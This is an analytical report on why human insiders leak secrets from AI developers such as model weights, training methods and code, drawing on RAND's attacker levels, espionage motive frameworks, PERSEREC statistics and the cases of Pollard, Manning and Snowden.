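# Ideological and Mercenary Insiders as Sources of AI Leaks

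## What can an insider leak from an AI developer?

Companies that build advanced AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, keep much of their work secret. Their employees and contractors need those secrets to do their jobs, and any of them can pass material to someone outside. Some leakers want money, a better job or a head start for their own company. Others act for a cause, a country or what they take to be the public interest. Espionage researchers have long sorted such people by motive, most often with the list MICE (money, ideology, coercion or compromise, and ego). Sorting them this way is useful to an AI developer only if motive helps predict what a person will take, who will receive it, how the leak will be discovered and what might prevent it.

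In this report, an insider is a person who has, or recently had, authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or secrets. This includes contractors, suppliers' staff and a researcher who left last month. A leak is an insider's deliberate, unauthorised transfer of confidential material to anyone outside the organisation, whether or not the recipient publishes it. Giving a file to a foreign intelligence service is therefore a leak, as is giving one to a newspaper. An ideological insider leaks mainly to serve a cause or loyalty rather than for personal gain. A mercenary insider leaks mainly for money, a better job or a business of their own. Both definitions include "mainly" because many people have more than one motive.

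### What falls outside the definition

A researcher who resigns in protest has not leaked anything by resigning, and a former employee who criticises the company in public may draw only on opinion and published facts. Either could go on to disclose confidential material, but concern about safety is not evidence that they have. Whistleblowers, people who report suspected wrongdoing or danger, leak nothing when they report inside the company. If they take confidential documents outside it without permission, that is a leak in the sense used here, even where the law protects them and whether or not they were right to do it.

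Developers also share secrets on purpose. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes how a developer can give auditors full access to a model before release. The auditors then become insiders, and a leak occurs only if one of them passes the secrets on without authorisation.

An AI developer can expose as much by accident as an insider can on purpose. Value The Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* reports that Anthropic accidentally left nearly 2,000 source-code files open for about three hours, and OpenAI briefly showed some customers a menu of unreleased models. Neither incident was a leak, because nobody chose to transfer anything.

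Outsiders can break in without an insider's help. According to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026), researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's private code in a security test. Outsiders can also copy much of what a model does by questioning it and training another model on the answers. International Business Times UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms* (2026) reported that US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale. This method requires customer accounts but no insider, and it produces an imitation of the model rather than a copy of its files.

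### Weights

A model's weights are the long list of numbers that training produces. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, defines them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Leading developers rarely publish how many parameters their models have, but a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fill a terabyte. That much data fits on a portable drive but is too large to email, and copying it across a company's network produces traffic that a security team can look for. Developers can also keep weights in one place, on guarded servers, so that few people ever have access to a copy.

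Anyone with enough of the right chips can use stolen weights at once. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up to the 2024 report, that the thief gains "immediate, deployable capability" and needs no further research. Running a leading model takes a rack of servers, which most hobbyists can't get but almost any government or large technology company can. The thief also avoids the cost of developing the model, which Bengio and colleagues put at hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps to itself). They add that a malicious holder could remove the safeguards that make the model refuse harmful requests.

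Specialists talk most about theft by states. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 people from industry, government and research. The item ranked most important was a government strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets.

Nobody can recall weights once they are public. Hosting sites can take copies down, which stops casual users, but Bengio and colleagues point out that determined users will find copies stored elsewhere. A private sale may be worse for the developer, because if the buyer keeps quiet, there is nothing to take down and the developer may never learn that a second copy exists.

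### Algorithmic insights

An insider can also leak something less tangible, the knowledge of how to make models better or cheaper. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. These include designs and data recipes used before or during training, methods for improving a model after its main training, and ways to run the finished model at lower cost. The definition excludes raw data, computing hardware and the weights themselves, though someone who holds the weights can work out some of the insights that went into them.

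Insights can range from a trick that takes a few sentences to explain to a complete training system with tens of thousands of lines of code. When the RAND team sorted its experts' remarks, it described insights as ideas that one person could share in a 30-minute call, including knowledge of what does not work. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, is a compact idea of this kind. Participants said that something that important could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The team saw no strong correlation between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend.

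Leaked methods save the recipient computing power. For language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. Over a year, that is a reduction by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, which the RAND team rounds to three. On that trend, a laboratory that obtains a year's worth of a rival's methods could match a given result with roughly a third of the computing it would otherwise need, and could use the same methods again in its next model.

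But the recipient has to be able to use the knowledge. A training recipe is worth little to someone without chips, data and engineers, unless they can sell it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Stealing the method before its publication would not have given a thief a model to run, but a thief who already had a language model could have used it to make that model and every later one far more usable.

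Nobody can make a recipient forget a leaked idea, but the idea becomes less valuable when rivals discover it independently or a better method replaces it. The RAND team thinks some insights give an advantage for only weeks and others for years.

To take weights, an insider must copy a very large file from a guarded place, which is hard to do by mistake. An insider can take an insight just by remembering it, and this makes it harder to decide what counts as a leak. Researchers often change employers, and they can use their general skills in a new job without leaking anything. Deliberately explaining a former employer's secret training method is a leak, but a lot of ordinary work falls between these two cases. RAND observes that former employees may not even recognise that what they know is proprietary.

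### Code, designs, documents and logins

Source code is easier for an insider to take than weights but harder than insights. According to Value The Markets, the files that Anthropic exposed contained more than 500,000 lines. At forty characters a line, that is about 20 megabytes, which fits on any memory stick but is far too much to memorise. Rival engineers can learn methods from the code, and attackers can search it for flaws. After a leak, the developer can change passwords and rewrite the weak parts, but it cannot retrieve the copies.

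Chip and data-centre designs are also sets of files, often large ones. Fewer people can use them. A chip design is of little use without engineers to develop it and a factory to make the chip, and a data-centre plan helps only someone about to build a large data centre. The likely users are therefore other technology companies and states with a chip industry. Like an insight, a design loses value as newer generations replace it, though the owner can hardly redesign hardware that is already running.

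An insider could leak internal safety findings, which can be very short. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies disclosed those results themselves, but a similar undisclosed result would fit in a paragraph, and a journalist, regulator or campaign group could act on it without owning any chips. A rival would gain less from it. Details of how to get round a safeguard, however, would help anyone who wanted to misuse the model. The developer can fix the flaw, but the public will still know that it existed.

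Much the same is true of executives' messages. An insider can leak them with a screenshot, and they are valuable for what they reveal about executives' decisions and candour. Courts, reporters and competitors can use them. Spies have an interest too. Bengio and colleagues include an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems in their list of security breaches at leading AI companies.

An insider can also leak access to a model without handing over any files. In April 2026 Anthropic was investigating unauthorised use of Mythos, a model it had restricted to 40 large technology firms because of its value to hackers. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* relayed a Bloomberg report that a small group from a private online forum had got in through a computer system for Anthropic's outside vendors. This was a leak if someone with a legitimate login let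 the group in on purpose, and a hack if the group found its own way in. Access is the easiest of these losses to reverse because the developer can close the account, though the users keep whatever they produced in the meantime.

### RAND's five levels of attacker

To decide how much protection a secret needs, a developer has to specify which attackers to protect it from. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use five levels of attacker from the 2024 report on model weights.

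| Level | Roughly comparable to | Time and budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | One capable security professional | Several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals; also insiders, who have far fewer resources but significant access | Several months, up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
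| 4 | 100 people from several professions, with state support | A year, up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| 5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years, up to $1 billion | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The RAND report groups a lone disgruntled employee with a criminal syndicate because, according to a footnote, robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, even though the specific measures only partly overlap. The grouping doesn't imply that the attackers are alike, and motive plays no part in the levels. Nor does the grouping cover every insider, since the report puts operatives whom a state has planted in a company under level four.

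Each level of attacker has a matching security level, and level three is the first that can likely thwart insiders. According to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli news report relaying the Financial Times, new assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below that level. Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official, told the Financial Times that neither company fully meets level three. A company can miss the level through gaps in its defence against outside criminals, so missing it does not establish that either company is weak against its own staff.

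The RAND team's evidence on insights comes from expert judgement. Twenty specialists contributed to a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, ten in person and ten in writing, and the team interviewed eight experts at more length. Participants judged whether each route of attack was feasible for each level of attacker, and the team turned their yes-or-no answers into scores from one to five. The final catalogue has 44 routes, 38 from the earlier study of weights and six new ones.

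The experts worried most about routes that go through people. Seven of the 44 routes fall under human intelligence, the spy services' term for getting secrets from people. These are bribes and cooperation, extortion, seduction, placing one's own candidate in a job, pressuring the organisation itself, former employees, and elicitation, which means drawing out secrets in seemingly innocent conversation. The experts rated attacks through former employees as feasible even for the weakest class of attacker.

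That finding is limited evidence about deliberate betrayal. Much of the worry was about employees accidentally revealing information in casual conversation or conference talks, which is carelessness by the definition above. The panel was also small and weighted toward security specialists, with only one participant who had expertise in AI research. Its ratings reflect what experts think is possible, not how many incidents have occurred.

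The catalogue by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues covers both ideological and mercenary insiders in two of its entries. The entry on "bribes and cooperation" includes employees who take payment, serve a cause or want revenge. The entry on former employees lists ideological reasons and a better position at a competitor. The catalogue does not estimate how common either type of insider is.

### Has anyone stolen a leading model's weights?

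Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. That still appears to be true a year later. A ynet report of 6 December 2026 presents the theft of OpenAI's or Anthropic's weights as a fear and describes no actual case. The Hacktron test reached private code, and the Mythos episode involved use of a model.

The lack of publicly known leaks is weak evidence that none have happened. A state that had bought model weights would have good reason to keep them off the internet, and a developer that discovered the loss might tell only its own government.

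Although the record shows no theft of weights in the narrow sense, weights have leaked in other ways. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online, about a week after Meta began giving them to approved researchers. In January 2024 Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a version of one of Mistral's older models. The employee had legitimate access to the file but no permission to share it, so this was an insider leak of weights.

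## How do investigators classify insiders' motives, and how reliable are the classes?

Mensch described the employee who leaked Mistral's model as over-enthusiastic. That could mean vanity, generosity or a belief that models should be open to everyone, and outsiders seldom learn more about a leaker's motives. Investigators who want a firmer answer usually take their classes of motive from espionage research, which has better evidence, including court records, damage assessments and long interviews with convicted spies.

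### MICE

Charney and Irvin (2016), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, trace the MICE list to a memoir by Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979, though they think the idea probably circulated before he published it. Recruiters use the four motives on the list to decide what to offer a potential spy, and security staff can use them to guess what an employee might accept.

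The money motive covers both need and greed. Charney and Irvin mention people who want to pay for a relative's medical treatment or a child's education. At an AI developer, a contractor in debt might sell a login, a researcher might take an old employer's training recipe to a better-paid job, and an engineer might found a start-up on company code. The researcher and the engineer may have no money troubles.

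Charney and Irvin define an ideology as a shared set of beliefs about how the world is or ought to be. *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, Burkett's 2013 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, gives the example of Ana Montes, a US military intelligence analyst who spied for Cuba for more than 16 years and took no salary for it. An employee of an AI developer might publish model weights because they believe nobody should own them, give a worrying test result to a journalist, or send chip designs to a country they feel they belong to. People can also adopt a cause as an excuse for something they already wanted to do, and from outside this looks much the same as acting on sincere belief.

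Coercion means that somebody forces the insider to act, for example by threatening relatives. An intelligence officer might tell an engineer in San Francisco that her brother's freedom depends on her handing over training code. She might comply even if she needs no money, detests the government threatening her and cares nothing for status. Communist intelligence services used this method on people with family behind the Iron Curtain, and blackmailers also threatened to expose gay officials. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans*, a study of 209 people for the US Defense Department, writes that both pressures largely disappeared from the 1990s. Threats to relatives could return, because AI developers employ many people with families abroad, some of them in countries whose governments badly want the technology. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts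 warn Congress* (2026) reports that former officials expect China to use a range of intelligence-gathering techniques against American AI companies. Relatives abroad give others a way to put pressure on an employee, but having them is not evidence that the employee has leaked anything.

Compromise works more slowly. Suppose a consultancy pays an engineer a few hundred dollars for a phone call about the chip market, and the engineer accidentally reveals something confidential. The caller now has a recording that could end the engineer's career, and can ask for more information. Steptoe's *FBI Warns of Evolving Tactics in Trade Secret Theft and Economic Espionage* reports an FBI official's account of recruiters who pose online as consulting firms, commission a harmless research paper, and then ask for company secrets.

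According to Burkett, CIA training discourages coercion because coerced agents tend to be resentful and do just enough to escape punishment. A developer might therefore lose less to a coerced insider than to a willing one, though a single delivery of model weights would be enough to cause serious harm.

Ego is the most loosely defined of the four motives. Levchenko seems to have meant a taste for challenge and adventure. Burkett includes revenge, and doubts that excitement lasts, because most of a spy's life is dull and demanding. Praise does more to keep an agent going. An AI engineer might leak news of unreleased models to gain standing in an online group that prizes it, much as the American airman Jack Teixeira shared military secrets with a chat group. A recruiter can also offer status. For example, a foreign institute might invite a junior researcher to lecture and treat them as an authority,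 which their own managers may not do.

Some insiders mostly want to be proved right. A researcher whose managers rejected a method could take it to a rival that will build it. Another, whose colleagues dismissed their warnings, could leak test results that support those warnings. The second leak would look ideological, and may be. Investigators could better judge the motive if they knew whether the researcher would have been just as content to see the results come out under someone else's name.

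### Burkett's alternative

Burkett thinks MICE has outlived its usefulness. American recruiters in the Second World War were instructed, in capital letters, not to try to buy people. By the Cold War, money was the first motive that came to mind. Burkett argues that MICE teaches officers to look for weaknesses and control agents with money, which leaves agents who believe in the work feeling like hired help.

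It also does a poor job of explaining how a spy's motives develop. In 1985 Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington, hoping to avoid bankruptcy by selling information once, for $50,000. Victor Cherkashin of the KGB paid him, then told him that the KGB cared only about his safety and could protect him only if it knew who might inform on him. Ames wrote down the names of virtually every CIA source in the Soviet Union. His need for money explains why he went to the embassy, but it doesn't fully explain why he kept spying for nine years.

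Burkett proposes replacing MICE with RASCLS, an acronym for six principles of influence described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini. Reciprocation makes people feel they owe something in return for a favour, such as help with a visa. Authority makes them more willing to go along with someone who seems important or well connected. Scarcity makes an offer more attractive because it is about to expire. Commitment (or consistency) is the wish to act in line with what one has already said or done, so a recruiter first asks for something trivial, classically an internal telephone directory. Liking makes people agree more readily to requests from someone who resembles or flatters them. Social proof is the reassurance that others have done the same.

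Herbig describes a case that fits several of these classes. In the late 1990s James Fondren, a retired US Air Force officer, was trying to start a consulting business. Tai Shen Kuo, an acquaintance from his country club, asked him to write opinion papers for a friend in Hong Kong and passed on between $800 and $1,500 for each. Kuo also took Fondren to China, where they played golf with the friend, who worked for the Chinese government. Fondren kept writing the papers after he returned to work for the US military in 2001, and some of them then contained classified material. An AI engineer who consults on the side could start leaking in the same way, without ever making a decision that felt like betrayal.

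But RASCLS can't replace a list of motives, because it explains how a recruiter gets someone to agree and keep agreeing, and many insiders have no recruiter. Herbig found that 60% of the Americans who began spying after 1990 had volunteered. Cialdini also didn't run experiments on spies, and Burkett applies the six levers to Ames and others in hindsight, when it is easy to find a lever for everything that happened. The levers are probably most useful for teaching staff to recognize a recruiter's approach.

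### Grievance and failure

The MICE framework has no category for grievance. *RASCLS vs. Ransomware* (Payne and Mienie, 2023) adds one and calls the result MICE+G. Its example is Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the United States and Britain in the early 1960s and felt that his superiors had unfairly denied him a promotion. Burkett lists him among spies who acted from ideology. Penkovsky could have had both motives, but if investigators must pick one, their choice will depend on which part of his life they find more telling.

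At an AI developer, the grievance might be a lost promotion, a layoff or a name missing from a paper. Charney and Irvin stress that the insider only has to believe the injustice is real, and add that spies with a grudge against their own agency often still see themselves as patriots. Similarly, an AI researcher could resent the company's managers and still believe in its mission.

Longer lists of motives don't settle disputes over classification. CREST's *FIREPLACES and Informant Motivation*, a British guide for people who handle informants, lists ten motives, including protection from enemies and the hope of a shorter prison sentence. It separates money from lifestyle, but it isn't obvious which category fits a bribe that an informant spends on a car.

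David Charney, the psychiatrist who wrote with Irvin, instead traces nearly all the motives to a single source, "an intolerable sense of personal failure, as privately defined by that person". Irvin defends the theory by arguing that a MICE motive alone doesn't make someone spy, just as having a car doesn't make someone speed. In this theory, money or a cause is only a means for the spy to recover some self-esteem. Coercion is the exception, since a blackmailed spy recovers none. Ames later described his own motive in similar terms, saying he had wanted the money as proof that he was not a failure.

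In *True Psychology of the Insider Spy*, Charney (2010) describes visiting three captured spies for up to two hours a week over a year, as a consultant to their defence, and studying other cases from published accounts. His access was unusually close, but all three spies had wanted money, according to Herbig, so the interviews are weak evidence about people who leak for a cause. Charney's theory of privately defined failure is also hard to test, because nobody else can observe such a failure and far more people feel like failures than ever betray an employer. Irvin raises that difficulty but does not resolve it.

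### What PERSEREC counted

The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) has tried to quantify insiders' motives. The US Defense Department set it up in 1986, after the Navy's John Walker turned out to have spied for the Soviet Union for 20 years. Its 1992 report covered 117 American spies, and the number rose to 150 in the 2002 report, 173 in 2008 and 209 in Herbig's 2017 study. Where the evidence of spying was clear, the reports include some people who were never convicted, such as defectors and suspects who died before trial. They can't include spies who were never discovered.

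Coders used a codebook to assign each spy's motives from press reports, books and scholarly articles. They did not interview the spies. If they found several motives, they ranked them as primary, secondary and tertiary, which Herbig calls "necessarily a subjective judgment". She prefers evidence from the time of the crime to explanations the spy offers after arrest, but for some spies only the later explanation is available.

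The table shows the percentage of people in each period whose only or primary motive was the one named. Herbig groups people by the year they began spying.

| Sole or primary motive | 1947–1979 (68 people) | 1980–1989 (74 people) | 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Divided loyalties | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Disgruntlement | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Ingratiation (pleasing someone) | 7% | 9% | 10% |
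| Coercion | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Thrills | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Recognition or ego | 0% | 1% | 1% |

Money was the most common main motive in every period, but in the last one 25 people spied mainly for money and 24 mainly from divided loyalties. If the coders had moved one person from money to divided loyalties, the order would have reversed.

The results also depend on whether one counts motives or people. Herbig's summary gives money as a motive for 28% of the most recent group, but the table behind that figure counts motives, and many people had more than one. Money appears 37 times among 67 people, so it played some part for 55% of them. Counted the same way, divided loyalties played a part for 45%, disgruntlement for 30%, and recognition, which was almost never the main motive, for 27%.

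According to Washingtonian magazine, PERSEREC's 2008 study found that divided loyalties were the sole motive in 20% of cases before 1990 and 57% after. In the 2017 data, they were the sole motive for only nine of the 67 people in the latest group, which is 13% of the whole group or 41% of the 22 people with a single motive. The 57% was probably also a share of single-motive spies, and cases added since 2008 would account for the rest of the difference.

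Herbig defines "divided loyalties" broadly, as a commitment to another country or cause that the person puts before the United States. The class covers both a communist and someone who loves their parents' homeland. War on the Rocks' *The Big Breach* treats these as separate motives and describes ideological spies as rare since the late 1970s. This report's definition of an ideological insider includes both, as Herbig's class does. The two motives can still lead to different recipients, because a person loyal to a country will usually want its government to have the material, while a person with a cause may prefer a newspaper.

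Loyalty to another country is also not confined to immigrants. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* relays a report that US officials considered barring foreign employees of American AI labs from access to the most advanced models, until industry objected. All the spies PERSEREC studied were American citizens, so its figures can't show whether such a ban is justified. But in the latest group, 30 people had divided loyalties among their motives, and 13 of them had been citizens from birth.

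Another mismatch, which matters more for AI, is that Herbig counts the hope of a better job under recognition, while the definition of a mercenary insider treats someone who takes files to a rival to win a better job as acting for gain. The same engineer would be classified differently under the two schemes, so PERSEREC's shares can't simply be applied to AI developers. Those shares come from cases involving government secrets, where the buyers were mostly foreign governments and insiders could seldom move to a job with the recipient.

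The most useful finding may be that few spies had one clear motive. Two-thirds of those who began spying after 1990 had several motives, up from about a third of those who began before 1980. Some of that rise could reflect fuller reporting on recent cases, but only 16 of the 67 acted purely for money or purely from divided loyalties.

### Jonathan Pollard

Jonathan Pollard, an analyst in US naval intelligence, gave Israel large quantities of classified documents between June 1984 and his arrest in November 1985. He pleaded guilty, received a life sentence and left prison on parole after 30 years. His loyalty to Israel and the payments he received are both well documented, and people have argued ever since about which motivated him.

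In *Defendant Jonathan J. Pollard's First Memorandum in Aid of Sentencing*, Pollard told the court that he had acted for Israel's survival. He described a childhood among relatives who had escaped the death camps, years of wanting to emigrate, and a visit to Dachau that left him feeling obliged to protect other Jews. He said he had volunteered, had worked for nearly six months without pay, and had planned to give all the money back. He called the money a "corruptive secondary by-product" and said he felt dirty taking it.

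The CIA's damage assessment, *The Jonathan Jay Pollard Espionage Case* (1987), details Pollard's pay and his earlier money problems. At a meeting in Paris in November 1984, the Israelis set his pay at $1,500 a month, roughly his Navy salary after deductions. They also bought a diamond and sapphire ring for his fiancée. Early in 1985 they raised the salary to $2,500, and that summer they promised to put $30,000 a year into a Swiss account. Pollard had needed money before the payments began. He had bounced cheques, paid his rent late and borrowed from a colleague, and in July 1984, just after he first met his Israeli handler, a credit union reported him behind on a loan of $4,175.

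Pollard's financial and ideological motives were hard to separate even at the time. At the Paris meeting where they agreed on Pollard's salary, Rafi Eitan, the Israeli official in charge, gave him an alarming briefing on how Syria could overrun Israel, and Pollard took part in a ceremony that made him an Israeli citizen. Pollard later described a motive closer to ego than to greed. He wrote that he took the payments as a sign of how well he was doing because he had no other measure of his worth to Israel.

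The CIA assessment contains more evidence of ego. As a student, Pollard boasted of working for Israeli intelligence. In 1980 he lied to his Navy superiors about contacts in South Africa, and later admitted he had done so to impress people. That year he also disclosed classified information to a South African attaché without permission. A clinical psychologist found him grandiose and manipulative. Pollard also had grievances, because he believed that colleagues were hostile to Israel and were withholding information it was entitled to.

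Ben-Ami Kadish, an engineer at a US Army arsenal, gave documents to Israel from 1979 to 1985 through one of Pollard's handlers. Herbig classes Kadish under divided loyalties because he took no money, but mentions hints that someone quietly looked after him later. Whether an insider received a salary may depend partly on the handler's preference.

### Which motive counts?

On payments alone, Pollard was a mercenary. Other rules give other answers.

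An investigator who goes by the stated motive would call Pollard ideological. This rule is easy to apply, but it lets leakers classify themselves. Pollard stated his motive in writing to the judge who would sentence him, and Herbig observes that spies tend to judge their past intentions generously once they are caught. Handlers also have their own interests in how a spy's motives are described. By Pollard's account, Eitan called him a mercenary in the press while the Israeli government was disowning the operation.

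Classifying insiders by their earliest motive is an improvement because it favours evidence from before the arrest, but the result depends on where the investigator starts the story. The first motive was loyalty if the story starts with the Israelis in 1984, but probably a wish to seem important, unrelated to Israel, if it starts with the South African attaché in 1980. The rule also gives weight to a motive for being early, even if that motive alone would never have led to a leak.

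It is better to ask which motive the leak depended on. Pollard would probably have approached Israel without pay, because he worked for it for about five months before anyone agreed a salary. It is hard to see why he would have gone to the Israelis without his attachment to Israel, so his decision to start was ideological. His reason for continuing is less clear, because without the salary he might have stopped in 1985 or carried on.

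Some evidence weakens the ideological label for Pollard, though not enough to overturn it. In the spring of 1984, he and his fiancée asked a friend to act as a go-between and stressed what the scheme could earn. They may have said this only to tempt the friend. Pollard also admitted that he had expected a later job in Israel's defence industry, which counts as gain even without a salary, but he said he wanted the job so he could go on helping Israel.

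In this report, an insider is ideological or mercenary according to the motive without which they would not have started leaking. The start matters most because it is the decision a developer hopes to prevent, but any different reason for continuing should be noted separately. A case is mixed if the leak needed both motives, or if either would have been enough. If the evidence doesn't show which class applies, the motive is unknown.

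Investigators have to infer which motive caused a leak, because nobody can rerun it with one motive removed. The best evidence is what people did before they had a reason to explain themselves. Useful evidence includes whether they leaked before anyone offered payment, turned money down, would have dealt with any buyer, or stopped when the payments ended. An engineer who accepts a rival's job offer and then copies files to take along is a mercenary, even if the engineer also praises open science. Someone who gives documents to a reporter and signs a book contract a year later is ideological, unless they had the contract in mind from the beginning.

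## What do Manning, Snowden and Teixeira show about leaking without pay?

Chelsea Manning, Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira all worked for the US government and gave its secrets to outsiders between 2009 and 2023. Nobody has shown that any of them took money for it. It is about right to say that Manning acted out of conviction, and defensible to say so of Snowden, but wrong for Teixeira. Payment is one of the easier motives to check, so an investigator who finds none may be inclined to assume conviction even in a case like Teixeira's.

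### Manning

In late 2009 Manning, then in her early twenties and known as Bradley, was an army intelligence analyst at a base near Baghdad. She had access to SIPRNet, the American military's classified network, which held millions of documents. Vergun (2013), in *Manning guilty of 20 specifications, but not 'aiding enemy'*, an army news report on her trial, relays the prosecution's account. She copied about 380,000 reports of attacks and other incidents from Iraq and 90,000 from Afghanistan to a memory card and later to her home computer. She also took diplomatic cables, assessments of detainees at Guantánamo Bay and video of an American helicopter attack. According to Taipei Times (2013), she sent out more than 700,000 documents in all.

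The Express Tribune reported that Manning told the court she had first tried the Washington Post, the New York Times and Politico, and then settled on WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked material. She took full responsibility for the decision. KTOO's *Bradley Manning Says He Leaked Classified Info To ‘Spark A Domestic Debate’* (2013) quotes her as wanting a public debate about the role of the military and American foreign policy.

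Manning's lawyer, David Coombs, argued that she had chosen the material carefully. He said she could have taken everything on the network and had taken only what she thought would show American policy harming innocent people. But she chose whole collections of documents rather than individual ones. She can't have known what most of the 700,000 documents contained, because reading them at one a minute for eight hours a day would have taken four years, and she was in Iraq for less than a year.

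The prosecutor, Major Ashden Fein, told the court that Manning was on an ego trip. He said she enjoyed the press coverage and photographed herself smiling with the memory card. He also said that foreign governments would gladly have paid millions for such information. If that is true, it is hard to see her as a mercenary, because she gave it away. A wish for fame doesn't fit very well either, since she leaked anonymously, though she did want somebody to know. She confided in Adrian Lamo, whom she had met online, and he reported her to the FBI. Coombs used her conversations with Lamo and another friend to argue that she had thought she was acting patriotically. Those conversations are better evidence than her statement in court because they predate her arrest. Manning belongs under ideology, since it is hard to see why she would have sent anything without her political aim.

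Manning's colleagues had seen worrying behaviour. The Los Angeles Times' *Army neglected to address Bradley Manning’s instability, defense says* (2013) describes a counselling session in December 2009 at which she flipped over a table with two computers on it. A warrant officer thought she was heading for a weapons rack and restrained her. Another time she lay curled up on a storeroom floor with a knife at her feet. Her supervisors sent her for counselling but did not file the formal report that could have led to the loss of her security clearance. One of them compared the table incident to a temper tantrum. Her master sergeant, Paul Adkins, testified that the unit needed analysts and that one soldier had already stayed behind after a heart attack.

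The lawyers disagreed about whether Manning began leaking around Thanksgiving 2009 or in January 2010. HuffPost pointed out that, on either date, an earlier warning from Adkins might have ended her access before she sent the large collections. That is plausible, but her supervisors had seen distress, and most distressed soldiers don't leak. In April 2010 she emailed Adkins a photograph of herself in a wig and makeup under the subject line "My Problem", and he took a month to tell his superiors. By her own account, she had already sent the war reports and the cables, so a faster response to the email would have prevented little.

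One supervisor, Jihrleah Showman, did testify to something closer to disloyalty. She said Manning had told her in August 2009 that the flag meant nothing to her. Showman also said she had warned Adkins about a "possible spy". Courthouse News reported that Showman admitted under cross-examination that she had never mentioned the remark in her supervisory reports. Manning had also punched her, so her testimony calls for some caution. The other clues in the Los Angeles Times' *Manning’s supervisor describes brawl, suspicions he was a spy* (2013), such as working long hours and keeping to oneself, would describe many analysts.

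Manning pleaded guilty to ten charges. In July 2013 the judge convicted her on 20 counts in all, including several under the Espionage Act, but acquitted her of aiding the enemy. The judge then sentenced her to 35 years. President Obama commuted the sentence in January 2017, and she left prison that May after about seven years. She went back to jail in 2019 for refusing to testify to a grand jury about WikiLeaks and was released the following year (Michigan Public, 2022).

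### Snowden

From the spring of 2012, Snowden was a systems administrator in Hawaii for Dell, a contractor to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), the fullest official account of what he did there, he began mass downloads on 12 July 2012 with two ordinary tools, one of which, wget, Manning had also used. He searched other employees' network drives and persuaded several colleagues to give him their login credentials. His job already involved moving large numbers of files, so the copying set off no alerts. When a fellow administrator asked why his personal drive was so full, he gave an explanation that fitted his duties.

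In December 2012 Snowden wrote to the journalist Glenn Greenwald under a pseudonym, and in January 2013 he contacted the film-maker Laura Poitras. In March he moved to another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, as an analyst with wider access, and drove back to his old desk after hours to copy files out. In May he told his supervisor that he needed medical treatment and flew to Hong Kong. Booz Allen started looking for him on 3 June, because his leave had run out. Greenwald's first article appeared on 5 June, and Snowden revealed himself as the source on 9 June.

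The size of the leak is disputed, partly because people count different things. The committee relayed the intelligence agencies' estimate that Snowden removed nearly 1.5 million documents, not counting 374,000 blank ones. Keith Alexander, then NSA director, said in 2013 that Snowden had given journalists up to 200,000. According to the committee, by August 2016 the press had published or referred to less than a tenth of one per cent of the 1.5 million, or fewer than 1,500. Snowden has dismissed the official totals as far too high. In a 2014 interview with Wired, he said he had left traces so that investigators could tell which files he had copied and which he had only looked at, but that they had failed to follow them.

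Snowden was much more selective about recipients than about files. The committee found that his download tools copied everything they reached on internal websites, without singling out programmes that affected privacy. It thought that even he probably did not know everything he had taken. Snowden said in 2013 that he had evaluated every document he disclosed. Both accounts could be true if he sorted the files after copying them, though he would have had to sort 200,000 documents quickly.

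The House Intelligence Committee and Snowden disagree more sharply about his motive. Snowden says he wanted the public to decide whether the government should be watching it on such a scale. He has said his "breaking point" was the testimony that James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, gave Congress in March 2013. *Intelligence Committee Approves Snowden Report* (2016), which announced the committee's unanimous vote, calls him "a disgruntled employee".

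The committee's best evidence is the order of events. In June 2012 Snowden argued by email with an NSA manager, copied in an executive several levels higher and received a reprimand. A few weeks later he began the mass downloads, eight months before Clapper testified. He also searched the drives of people deciding whether to hire him for another job. In September he used stolen answers to pass the entrance test for a different NSA unit, then found its offer of around $70,000 inadequate because he believed he should have a grade that paid nearly $120,000.

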